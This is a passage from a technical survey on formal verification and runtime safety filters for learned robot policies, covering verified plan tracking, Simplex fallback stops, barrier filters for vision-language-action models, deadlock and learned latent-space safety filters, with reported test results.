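It also assumes that the robot always has a permitted action, and the indoor rules do not ensure this. Suppose the robot faces a flat wall 21 centimetres away. Every beam reads more than 0.2 metres, so the robot may drive forward. After one step the wall is less than 15 centimetres away, and the beams at 18 and 36 degrees to either side also read less than 0.2 metres. One rule now forbids turning left, another forbids turning right, and both forbid driving forward. The robot has no other actions. Turning would probably be harmless here, so the rules are at fault, but a shield that must pick a permitted action cannot do so. A backward calculation of the safe set would have exposed this gap.

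The beams must also detect the obstacle. Neighbouring beams are 18 degrees apart, so at 0.2 metres the gap between them is about 6 centimetres, wide enough for a chair leg. The rule against driving forward applies only when all three forward beams are short, so a thin post that blocks just one of them does not trigger it.

Corsi and colleagues transferred a version of the indoor policy to a real Stretch robot, in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The software gives the safety network an average of the last three to five laser scans, which arrive about ten times a second. If an object appears 15 centimetres away, a single older reading of 3 metres keeps the average of five scans above 0.2 metres, so the rules may take effect only after half a second. When a beam returns no reading, the software assumes that the path is clear for 3 metres. A surface that reflects the laser away from the scanner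 could therefore look like open space. These are questions of conformance, as in a perception contract, and verifying the safety network does not answer them.

For the hardware version, Corsi and colleagues certified 77.1% of the inputs, using 100 sample points per box instead of 3,500. A single box in which 0.5% of the inputs are unsafe would pass a 100-point test 61% of the time.

The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield on. With the shield off, it collided in 27.8% of episodes, or five out of 18. If the shield had made no difference, there would have been only about a 2% chance of all five collisions falling in the unshielded episodes, so it probably helped. The success rate was 61.1% either way. However, even if the episodes were independent, 18 without a collision give a 95% upper bound of about 15% on the collision rate with the shield on.

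Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot express hazards that require understanding the scene, such as a glass too close to the edge of a table. Their robots all choose among three or four fixed actions. Nobody has shown that a network with 64 hidden units can turn a short context vector into the hundreds of numbers in an arm's action chunk well enough for the arm to fold laundry.

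### Verified tracking of a generated plan

Nath and colleagues leave the large model unchanged and verify what happens after it produces a plan. The plan is a list of positions the robot should pass through, generated by a diffusion model, a flow-matching model or a vision-language model. A small tracking controller then steers the robot along it. The controller receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points of the plan, and it outputs motor commands. In most of the tests it had two layers of eight neurons.

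The plan is a list of constants in the proof, so the number of parameters in the model that generated it makes no difference. The analyst needs to bound only the tracking error. Suppose the controller halves the error at each step, and a disturbance can add up to 1 centimetre:

new error ≤ 0.5 · old error + 1 cm

A robot that starts 4 centimetres from the plan is then at most 3 centimetres away after one step and 2.5 after two, and the bound keeps shrinking towards 2 centimetres. If the plan stays at least 5 centimetres from every obstacle, the robot cannot hit one. Real robots have nonlinear equations of motion, so Nath and colleagues compute the bounds with a CROWN-based tool, over 100 steps at once.

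| Robot | Time covered | Time to compute the reachable tube |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 10 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Quadcopter in a plane, 6 state variables | 5 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions, 12 state variables | 5 seconds | 36 minutes |

For the three-dimensional quadcopter, the tube covers starting positions up to 10 centimetres from the planned one in each direction, assuming the orientation and velocity are known exactly. The small controller is essential, because when Nath and colleagues used a larger network with three layers of 256 neurons to drive the robot directly, the computed set grew without limit, even though the simulated runs stayed close together.

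The reachable tube can reveal rare failures that simulation would miss. For one quadcopter plan, a million random simulations produced only seven collisions. The tube overlapped the obstacle, so the program rejected the plan immediately. Overlap alone does not prove that a collision is possible, but the seven simulated collisions confirmed that it was.

In another test, the diffusion model generated 126 plans for the planar quadcopter. Of these, 78.5% were safe when the quadcopter executed the planned commands without feedback, and 94.4% were safe when it followed the plans with the tracking controller. All certified plans were safe because the program discards every plan it cannot verify. This filtering matters most when the planner is poor. When a vision-language model planned paths around circular obstacles, the robot followed them safely in only 16% of 50 trials.

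A robot in motion cannot wait 36 minutes for a proof, so Nath and colleagues build a library of certified plans in advance. At runtime, the large model generates a new plan, and the robot follows the most similar plan in the library. If the model sometimes goes left around an obstacle and sometimes right, the library can contain both routes. A plan that goes through the obstacle fails verification, so the library excludes it. This avoids the problem that Soh and Lim identified in continuous generators.

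The library must be large enough to contain a plan close to the one the model wants. If a randomly generated plan is close enough with probability p, the library needs about

ln(1/α)/p

plans to contain one with probability 1 − α. The formula assumes that there are no disturbances and that all plans close to the wanted one pass verification. For p = 1% and α = 5%, the program must generate 300 plans. Verifying them one after another would take about 10 hours for the planar quadcopter and more than a week for the three-dimensional one. A bench with ten loose parts could require a different library for every arrangement. When only the obstacles change, the program can reuse the stored tubes and check them against the new layout, which took 0.12 seconds in one test.

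The guarantee assumes that the controller has the robot's exact state, that the equations of motion are correct up to a bounded disturbance, and that someone has supplied the position of every obstacle. In two demonstrations on a real wheeled robot, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the path from a picture and a written instruction, and the robot stayed inside the computed tubes. One instruction was to drive over a burger but avoid all the other food and drink in the scene. The proof covers where the robot goes, but a person or another system must still specify to the verifier that the burger is not an obstacle.

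### What each design proves, assumes and costs

| Design | Result | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based training | in 99% of new starts, a camera shift changes the commands at the stored states by at most 0.111 units | new starts and camera shifts come from the same distribution as the calibration cases | 14 minutes of training; lower success on six of ten tasks |
| FEARL | the safety network obeys rules about single actions, for any context, in 79% to 99% of its simulated input domain, with up to 0.5% exceptions | the sensors detect the obstacles; a further argument links actions to motion | 23 seconds to 55 minutes of verification; up to 12 percentage points of success |
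| Verified tracking | the robot avoids known obstacles for 100 steps from every start in a box | known equations of motion, exact state, bounded disturbances | up to 36 minutes per plan; no new images while the robot follows it |

Only verified tracking produces a reachable tube, so it comes closest to proving a safety envelope. It does this by removing the camera from the loop, so the robot follows a fixed plan for 5 or 10 seconds, and the verified controller does not respond if someone steps into its path. FEARL keeps the camera in the loop but restricts its influence to a short context vector and a choice among a few actions. Huang and colleagues keep the most of an ordinary manipulation policy but obtain the weakest guarantee.

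How useful a partial proof is depends largely on whether the verified part determines the robot's final motion and whether its inputs include information about the danger. A tracking controller and FEARL's safety network both determine what the robot does next, but bounding one source of variation does not make an unsafe policy safe. FEARL's network also receives the distance to the obstacle, while a tracking controller does not, so verifying the controller requires information about every obstacle before the robot starts.

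VLA robots already have part of the structure that verified tracking requires. Once π0.7 has output a chunk, the commands that the robot will execute from it are fixed, and a simple PD controller follows them. Software could treat those commands as the plan and compute where the arm might go during the next 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, without analysing the policy. The method would still apply if the policy's weights changed, because the software would check each chunk as it arrives.

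The calculation would have to finish before the arm starts to move. Shen and Chou took 0.14 seconds to bound the motion of a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The tasks differ, so this isn't directly comparable with the 36 minutes above, but it suggests that checking chunks at runtime is becoming realistic for motion in free air. Motion involving contact remains difficult. The check would also have to include a safe way to stop from wherever the chunk ends, because a chunk can keep the arm inside its envelope for 0.3 seconds but leave it moving too fast to stop safely.

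## What can a safety filter guarantee when the policy is unverified?

A safety filter can keep a robot inside its envelope without any proof about the policy, provided that the robot can always fall back on a safe manoeuvre. Engineers choose a simple manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop, and prove that it is safe. At runtime, the filter allows each of the policy's commands only if the robot could still stop in time after carrying it out. Otherwise, the robot brakes. The proof requires a model of the brakes, the motors and the possible movements of people, which takes a few equations, but it doesn't require any analysis of the policy's billions of weights.

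### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It combines an advanced controller, which works well but has no safety proof, with a simple, certified baseline controller. A decision module forwards the advanced controller's commands until the next one would put the system in a state from which the baseline controller could not recover. For a VLA robot, the policy is the advanced controller and the fallback manoeuvre is the baseline.

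*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to show that the fallback is safe. Engineers can verify it in advance for every state in which the robot might need it. This requires something like the safe set from backward reachability, which is hard to compute for a six-joint arm because the state space has 12 dimensions. Alternatively, the software can compute a fallback from the robot's current state at run time and store the latest one it has proved safe. This takes far less computation because the software checks only one manoeuvre from one state.

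*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) proves that storing plans in this way is safe whatever the policy does. The proof shows by induction that the software always holds a plan that keeps the robot safe indefinitely from its current state.

- At the start, the robot stands still, and the stored plan is to keep standing still.
- At each step, the software builds a candidate plan from the policy's next command followed by a fallback. If it can prove the candidate safe before the deadline, the candidate replaces the stored plan. Otherwise it keeps the old plan. The robot then carries out the first command of whichever plan is stored.

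After the robot carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe from its new state, so the same argument holds at every later step. The policy only proposes commands, and the check rejects unsafe ones before they reach the motors. It also rejects unsafe fallbacks, so the program that generates them can be faulty too. Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft whose collision-avoidance logic came from imperfect neural networks. Two aircraft collided when using the networks alone, but with the check in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

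When a verification tool returns "unknown," the robot follows its stored plan, so loose over-approximations make it slower but not less safe. But the guarantee depends on the filter running correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety controller and decision module must execute in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system beneath them can invalidate the proof. Mehmood and colleagues suggest isolating the unverified controllers on their own hardware so they cannot crash a shared system.

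### Checking an action chunk

For each chunk that a VLA policy outputs, the filter can proceed as follows:

1. Turn the commands into a path with speeds and accelerations that the motors can achieve.
2. Take the next segment of the path and add a full stop from the end of that segment.
3. Compute the space the robot could occupy during the segment and the stop, including its tracking error.
4. Compute the space that people and other objects could occupy over the same period, from their measured positions, the measurement error and delay, and their top speeds.
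5. If the two never overlap, execute the segment and store the stop. Otherwise carry out the stop stored at the last successful check.

The length of the segment that the filter approves at once affects how close the robot can work to people. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and executes 0.3 seconds of each chunk, while a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. If the filter approves the whole 0.3 seconds at once, the robot may travel 0.55 metres before stopping, while the person travels 1.28 metres, so they must start at least 1.83 metres apart. If the filter approves one millisecond at a time, 1.05 metres is enough. The policy doesn't need to run faster, because the filter can check the same chunk hundreds of times against new measurements of the person.

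### How much room a stop needs

The 0.25 metres that this robot needs to brake from 1 metre per second leaves out two terms in Or's stopping formula, the reaction delay and the margin. Suppose that 0.2 seconds pass between a sensor reading and the start of braking, and that perception may overestimate the distance to an obstacle by 0.05 metres. If the low-level controller caps the speed at 1 metre per second, the robot needs

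0.25 m + (1 m/s × 0.2 s) + 0.05 m = 0.5 m

Half of that distance does not depend on the brakes. The speed cap matters because the policy remains in control during the delay. Without the cap, the policy could accelerate the robot at 2 metres per second squared to 1.4 metres per second before the brakes act, and the robot would need 0.78 metres.

The 0.2 seconds is the filter's delay, so a filter with its own fast sensors can use this figure even if the policy acts on images that are 0.7 seconds old. If the filter used those same images, it would need a metre.

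All of this assumes a stationary obstacle. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres in the 0.7 seconds between the sensor reading and the robot stopping, which raises the total margin needed to 1.62 metres. Halving the robot's speed reduces it to 0.93 metres. This margin doesn't help if the sensors never detect the person.

### Robot arms beside people

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) applied stored stopping maneuvers to robot arms controlled by learned policies. Its induction proof starts with the robot at rest. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to tasks that involve touch. Its filter, SARA shield, allows contact if the moving part of the robot has too little kinetic energy to cause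 pain or injury.

The limit depends on whether the robot could trap the person. In studies that Thumm and colleagues cite, critical skin injuries to a free hand required impact speeds 5 to 20 times those for a clamped hand. The filter therefore lets the arm move faster when it can rule out clamping. A table cannot trap a hand against part of the arm if the hand cannot reach the table, if the gap between the table and that part is wider than the hand, or if every point on that part is moving away from the table.

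The proof assumes that the system measures the person's pose with bounded error and delay, and Thumm and colleagues used motion tracking for this. It also assumes that no body part approaches at more than 1.6 metres per second. That figure comes from a safety standard, and a quick reach can exceed it. The arm must follow its planned path within a known tolerance. The filter also needs a map of the surfaces that could trap someone, and the person must not actively push into a painful contact.

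Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, applied this scheme to diffusion and VLA policies. Their filter, PACS, turns each chunk into a smooth trajectory and brakes only along that trajectory. It never steers the arm around a person, because a detour could take the arm to positions absent from the training data, where the policy behaves unpredictably. Römer and colleagues also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so slowing the arm does not make those inputs unusual. The filter runs a safety check 1,000 times a second, and each check takes 0.2 milliseconds.

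Römer and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person's hand, took blocks out of a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. The handover test included SmolVLA as well as a diffusion policy. Energy limits ranged from 0.265 joules for a free hand, through 0.014 for a clamped hand, to 0.001 for an eye. If the moving part of the arm acts like a 3-kilogram mass, these limits correspond to speeds of 42, 10 and 2.6 centimetres per second.

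Without the PACS filter, every run violated the safety constraint at some point, and the policies were in violation 56% of the time on average. A violation means that a contact above the limit was possible, not that one took place. With the filter, none of the 120 runs violated the constraint, and task success was 80%, compared with 79% without it. On the sorting task, runs with a barrier-function filter that pushes the arm away from the person succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 80% with PACS.

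In simulation, however, the diffusion policy completed 91% of its tasks with its usual controller and about 70% with PACS. Success was also 70% with the filter's trajectory planner running and its braking switched off, so braking did not cause the drop. Römer and colleagues suspect the cause was small errors in converting hand positions to joint angles.

### Barrier filters for VLA policies

Most filters designed for VLA policies in 2025 and 2026 use control barrier functions instead of a stored stop, and change each command only as much as the barrier inequality requires. They also have to determine which objects the robot may touch.

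*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a filter called AEGIS that attaches to an existing policy without retraining. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. Other software finds that object in the depth images and fits an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper, and the barrier function is the distance between the two. Correcting a command takes 0.36 milliseconds.

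Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the ellipsoid representing each one fully encloses it. Their pipeline can break this condition, because it discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre before fitting the ellipsoid. The proof also assumes that the actual velocity equals the commanded velocity, which lets them use distance alone as the barrier. With their settings, a gripper 5 centimetres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second. An arm that brakes at 2 metres per second squared would need 6.25 centimetres to stop from that speed.

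Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built from 1,600 simulated episodes with an obstacle near the target or in the robot's path. When the policy controlled both position and rotation, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. They attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified obstacles, inaccurate positions, ellipsoids that were too small, and parts of the arm that the filter does not protect.

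In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address obstacles that move during the task. They found that one of π0.5's attention heads, which weight parts of the image, reliably concentrates on the object the policy is about to handle. Their filter reads this head at every step, exempts that object, and treats all other tracked objects as obstacles. When the obstacles moved, collisions occurred in 27% of episodes with this filter, compared with 71% with a filter that received the obstacle's identity from the simulator and fixed its position at the start. When the obstacles stayed still, the fixed-position filter did better, with collisions in 21% of episodes against 27%.

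Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. Their design also weakens the independence that Simplex relies on, because the unverified policy influences which object the filter ignores. The filter has little time to spare, taking 49 of the 50 milliseconds available in each control cycle. If no command satisfies the constraints, the robot makes an emergency stop, but nothing shows that it will stop before contact.

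Protecting the whole arm requires a barrier function that covers a cluttered scene. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, obtain one by solving Poisson's equation,

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f

where f is negative throughout the free space and h is zero on every obstacle surface. The solution h is then positive everywhere in between. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and 1 and f = −2, it is h = x(1 − x), which is zero at both walls and peaks halfway. The software solves the equation on a grid built from sensor data and applies the barrier inequality to hundreds of points on the arm. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between points, so the surface between them is safe too. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points around that object.

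With these extra points protecting the held object, the full method avoided collisions in 91.2% of SafeLIBERO episodes, compared with 76.7% without them. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras did not capture, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk of the simulator's contact model. In one trial on a real arm, the robot completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and h stayed positive throughout. The guarantee still requires a map that includes every obstacle and a robot that can move away fast enough. The software updates the map's safety function 40 times a second, so a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 4 centimetres between updates.

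### Correcting the chunk while the policy generates it

A barrier filter that corrects one command at a time may not react until the obstacle is close. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, intervene earlier. π0.5 turns noise into a chunk in ten flow steps. After each step, their software predicts where the ten commands in the unfinished chunk would take the gripper, and computes the barrier value B at each position. It then finds the smallest change to the commands that satisfies

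B(j) ≥ 0.1 · B(j − 1)

for every position j. The policy continues from the corrected chunk, so its remaining flow steps can adapt the rest of the movement to the detour.

The method from English and colleagues avoided collisions in 82.8% of SafeLIBERO episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks. The gain was largest on long tasks, where success was 77%, compared with 44% for AEGIS. Obstacle positions came directly from the simulator, so perception errors cannot explain the remaining collisions. The constraints cover only the gripper, approximate obstacles as spheres, and assume that the arm responds instantly. They also end with the tenth command, and they don't require the robot to be able to stop safely from there, which the Simplex induction requires.

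| Filter | Collision-free episodes, without and with | Task success, without and with | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Hu and colleagues) | 17%, 69% | 58%, 68% | correct obstacle, fully enclosed; gripper only |
| Attention-guided (Park and colleagues), static obstacles | 18%, 73% | 56%, 69% | correct target and object tracking; gripper only |
| Attention-guided, moving obstacles | 24%, 73% | 69%, 69% | as above |
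| Poisson, whole arm (Wilkinson and colleagues) | 23%, 91% | 49%, 56% | complete obstacle map; accurate velocity tracking; firm grasp |
| Constrained flow matching (English and colleagues) | 19%, 83% | 51%, 82% | known obstacle positions; gripper only |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the tests count collisions differently and allow different movements. For example, AEGIS avoided collisions in 73% of episodes when Wilkinson and colleagues ran it under their own rules.

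### Why a safe next action is not enough

A filter can approve every action and still leave the robot with no way to finish its task. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call such a situation a safe dead end. In the simplest form of their theory, the best next action a is the one with the largest value of

(probability that the policy chooses a) × (probability of safe completion after a)

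Suppose a policy gives a shortcut a probability of 0.7 and a detour 0.3, and the robot finishes safely 10% of the time after the shortcut and 60% after the detour. Multiplying each option's probability by its rate of safe completion gives 0.07 for the shortcut and 0.18 for the detour, so the robot should take the detour.

Nguyen and colleagues use a score based on recent events, such as failed moves and collisions, instead of estimating the chance of safe completion. That estimate would require simulating many possible futures, which is too slow while a robot is running. Their software reconsiders an action only when something looks wrong, for example when the policy repeats a move that has just failed. In tests on simulated mobile robots that search for, pick up and fetch objects, the software reduced the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5% across six settings. The success rate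 stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy's.

Many violations remained. On the hardest setting, the average fell from 11.0 to 7.8 violations per episode. The method has no safety certificate because the score is not a calibrated estimate of the probability in the theory. In a small test with four simulated futures per candidate action, the share of tasks completed without any safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%.

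Staying inside a safety envelope does not guarantee that a robot will complete its task safely, because it can often stay inside by stopping permanently. A verified stop protects people from the robot, and looking ahead makes the robot less likely to need one.

### Lost tasks and deadlock

Filters raised the average success rate in most of the SafeLIBERO tests because collisions also ruin tasks. A robot that knocks over a bottle may no longer be able to see or reach its target. But success fell on some types of task. With AEGIS, it dropped from 54% to 46% on long tasks when the policy controlled both position and rotation. Hu and colleagues found that the filter sometimes lifted the gripper to heights that were rare in the training data, and the policy behaved erratically at those heights.

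A filter that prevents more collisions can also leave more tasks unfinished. In Wilkinson and colleagues' comparison, their Poisson filter had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but the two completed about the same share of tasks without a collision (52% and 54%). With the Poisson filter, 39% of episodes ended with neither a collision nor a completed task, about twice the share for AEGIS. Some failures occurred because the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter kept it from touching.

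Such a standoff is called a deadlock. Suppose a box stands directly between the gripper and its target, and the policy commands motion straight ahead. The smallest correction that satisfies the barrier inequality reduces the forward speed without adding sideways motion, so the gripper slows to a halt in front of the box. The camera image hardly changes, so the policy repeats its command and the robot stays there. Braking along the planned path also leaves the robot stuck unless the obstacle moves. A person usually moves away eventually, but Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles, such as the box, to future work on replanning.

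A stricter choice of actions can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with one that chose actions based only on the safety of the next movement. This second method cut the safety cost by 36% to 88%, more than their own method in every setting, but its task completion rate was 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points lower than the unmodified policy's. Part of the reduction in safety cost came from episodes that ended early.

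### When stopping is unsafe

The induction requires a state in which the robot can safely remain forever. For an arm bolted to a bench, standing still usually qualifies. An aircraft has no such state in mid-air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest fallbacks in which aircraft fly in separate circles until a person can intervene.

A walking humanoid has a similar problem. Its balance resembles that of an upside-down pendulum. To come to rest without taking a step, it must be able to push against the floor at a distance

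v / √(g/h)

ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its forward speed, h the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 metres per second and a height of 0.9 metres, this is 15 centimetres. If the toes reach only 10 centimetres ahead, the robot has to take another step, and freezing its joints would make it fall, perhaps onto the person the filter was meant to protect. The fallback must therefore include a step, a clear place to put the foot, and a proof that the robot balances afterwards. That brings back the hybrid dynamics of contact, and the robot needs motor power throughout the manoeuvre.

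Held objects complicate the fallback even for a stationary arm. Braking a downward movement at 2 metres per second squared increases the force needed to hold a part by about 20%, so a grip only just firm enough at rest would slip. A stop that cuts power to the gripper could drop the part. If the arm is holding a full cup or a pan of hot oil, the fallback may have to brake gently, which lengthens the stopping distance, or put the object down first.

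Stopping can also prolong an injury, because a robot that has pinned a hand against the table keeps squeezing if it holds its position. Thumm and colleagues limit the energy of the initial impact and rely on a separate reaction, such as backing away, to handle the clamping force that follows.

### Verify the policy first, or rely on the filter?

For hazards that engineers can express as distances, speeds or forces, it is better to start by verifying the filter than the policy. Verifying the filter requires modelling only one manoeuvre, which existing methods can handle in real time, while nobody can verify a whole VLA policy in closed loop. The proof also still holds after policy updates if the filter doesn't depend on the policy's internal signals.

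A proof about the policy would mainly help the robot get more work done. In a second theorem, which they call transparency, Mehmood and colleagues prove that the filter never intervenes if the policy only gives commands from which the robot can recover and the fallback generator and the check are as good as possible. Better training can bring a policy with no proof close to this ideal, and engineers can measure progress by counting interventions. The policies that Römer and colleagues tested were far from this ideal, since every unfiltered run violated the constraint.

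There is less reason to rely on the filter when the hazard has no simple physical description, such as handing over the wrong medicine, or when the robot cannot stop safely. The humanoid's recovery step is a good candidate for neural-network verification because a small network that reads joint angles and body tilt is much closer to what today's tools can handle than a VLA policy is. Engineers would then verify this fallback and leave the policy unverified.

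## How far can learned filters and failure detectors be trusted?

A safety filter based on distances and speeds cannot stop a robot from spilling a bag of sweets, because nobody has a formula for when a bag will spill. Engineers can instead train networks to recognise such failures in camera images and predict which actions lead to them. In tests, these learned filters have often prevented a third to two thirds of failures, but they offer no worst-case guarantee. Failure detectors are simpler, since they only raise an alarm when a policy seems about to fail and leave the response to other software or a person.

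### Reachability on learned features

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, carry out Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a latent state, the list of numbers into which a network compresses the camera images. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a world model on recordings of the robot. An encoder turns the images into a latent state z, and a second network predicts the next z from the current one and the robot's action.
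2. Label the recorded images that show a failure, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative for failures and positive otherwise.
3. Learn a value function V(z) with the same update that grid solvers use. Even in their simplest task z contains 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so they use reinforcement learning (trial and error) inside the world model's predictions.
4. At runtime, predict the next z under the policy's proposed action. If V is above a small positive threshold there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a learned safety policy takes over.

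Nakamura and colleagues tested their image-based safety policy on a simulated car, for which they could compute on a grid which starting states were safe in principle. From 250 such states, the car stayed safe in 240 cases under this policy and in 246 under a policy that learned from the car's true position and heading. In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others. A neighbouring block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it.

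They then tested a real arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles, using a policy they had deliberately trained on bad demonstrations. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four it spilled only one sweet. The world model had learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed the arm picking up the bag and spilling sweets.

### Where the guarantee is lost

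The Hamilton-Jacobi guarantee requires the true state, correct equations of motion, a correct failure set and an exact value function. A latent filter replaces all of these with learned approximations.

The encoder can lose information that affects safety. A camera image does not show how the sweets lie inside the bag, so two bags that will behave differently may produce the same z.

The learned dynamics can be wrong, particularly for objects absent from the recordings. The filter trained on a red Skittles bag also prevented spills from green and purple ones, but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of them, it began to override the motion before the spill but could not prevent it. World models can also make impossible predictions. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated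 car drives into a forbidden region that the training data never covered, and the world model predicts that the car will reappear somewhere safe. The value function learned from such predictions is too optimistic.

The labels cover only failures that someone has recorded and recognised, and the classifier makes further mistakes on new images.

The value function is approximate even if everything before it is correct. To make the training converge, the program discounts the future by a factor γ below 1:

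V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min( ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) )

Suppose ℓ is 1 before a failure and −1 from then on. If the robot is certain to fail in k steps whatever it does, the formula gives the current state a value of 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive for k = 7 or more, so the filter classifies the state as safe until six steps before the unavoidable failure. With γ = 0.99, the warning comes 68 steps before. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 extends the warning for γ = 0.9 from six steps to nine.

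The fallback is also learned, so the robot follows a network trained to keep V high rather than a proven stop. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance. Even a perfect solution would show only that the robot avoids failure as well as it can in the world as the model represents it.

### Noticing that the world model is wrong

Seo and colleagues try to detect unreliable predictions by training several networks to predict the next latent state and measuring how much the predictions disagree. The filter treats strong disagreement as a failure, so the value function also learns to avoid unfamiliar situations.

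A simulated arm tried to pull the middle block out of a stack from 1,000 starting positions. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter also overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the original, and 8% of its runs ended with neither a failure nor a completed task.

However, several networks can agree on the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

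Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly by comparing the predicted latent state, after each step, with the one that the encoder infers from the new image. It then uses the lowest value of V among all latent states within a radius of the next prediction, and this radius grows when recent predictions have been poor. In a test on a real arm that tips a tomato into a bin, they replayed recorded throws that had missed and gave the filter images that were ten steps old. Their filter prevented twice as many misses as the best competing filter.

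This filter can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, so a sudden change may cause a failure before the radius grows. In simulated tests with deliberately mistimed world models, the disagreement-based filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the arm.

### Filters that accept instructions

A latent filter normally enforces a fixed rule and must be retrained to enforce a new one. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, from August 2026, takes the rule as text, such as "avoid the milk box". It gets its latent state from the vision-language part of π0.5, which processes the camera images, the rule and the joint positions together.

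In a simulated pick-and-place task, the filter reduced the share of runs with a forbidden collision from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did respond to the wording of the rule. When the controller steered the arm towards an object in the pick-and-place scenes, the arm touched it 26% of the time if the rule named the object and 74% if it didn't. For objects absent from the filter's training, the rates were closer, at 52% and 60%.

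In pick-and-place, a version of the filter that received exact object positions from the simulator also had collisions in 46% of runs. Better vision alone would therefore not fix the results, and much of the weakness probably lies in the learned value function and safety policy.

The work also tested whether vision-language models could label the failures. Eleven models each judged 250 images that showed a violation of a stated rule and 250 that did not.

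| Model | Violations detected | Safe images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55% | 22% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 86% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 25% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9% | 2% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 2% | 0% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 1% | 0% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% |

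The best model overall missed 44% of the violations. Two models classified every image as safe, which gave them 50% accuracy. A filter trained on such labels would learn to classify many failures as safe, so the researchers used distances from the simulator instead. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better, but a single image often can't show whether the robot has already moved an object.

### A humanoid with a learned filter

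*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis from November, applied the method to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The filter changes only the commanded walking and turning speeds, and the robot's existing controller keeps it balanced. In simulation, the robot collided in 49% of runs without a filter, 30% with a camera-based filter, 20% with a laser-scanner filter, and 18% with a filter that used both sensors.

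Li then tested the real robot on ten courses with a bin close to its path. Without a filter, it hit the bin on all ten. With filters trained in simulation, it hit the bin eight times using the camera, three times using the scanner and twice using both. After the filters were trained further on 157 recordings from the real robot, the collisions fell to five, one and one. The scanner's filter probably transferred better from simulation because the scanner measures distance directly. One collision in ten runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence.

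### Detecting failure from the commands

Some monitors use only the commands a policy sends, so they work even when the developer keeps the weights private. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) used the SafeContract toolkit to compare several warning signs in three small robot policies: VQ-BeT, which chooses discrete action tokens; Diffusion Policy, which generates continuous motion from noise; and ACT, which outputs continuous action chunks.

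The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher on a warning sign than a randomly chosen successful one. The chance is 0.5 for a sign that doesn't help tell failures from successes.

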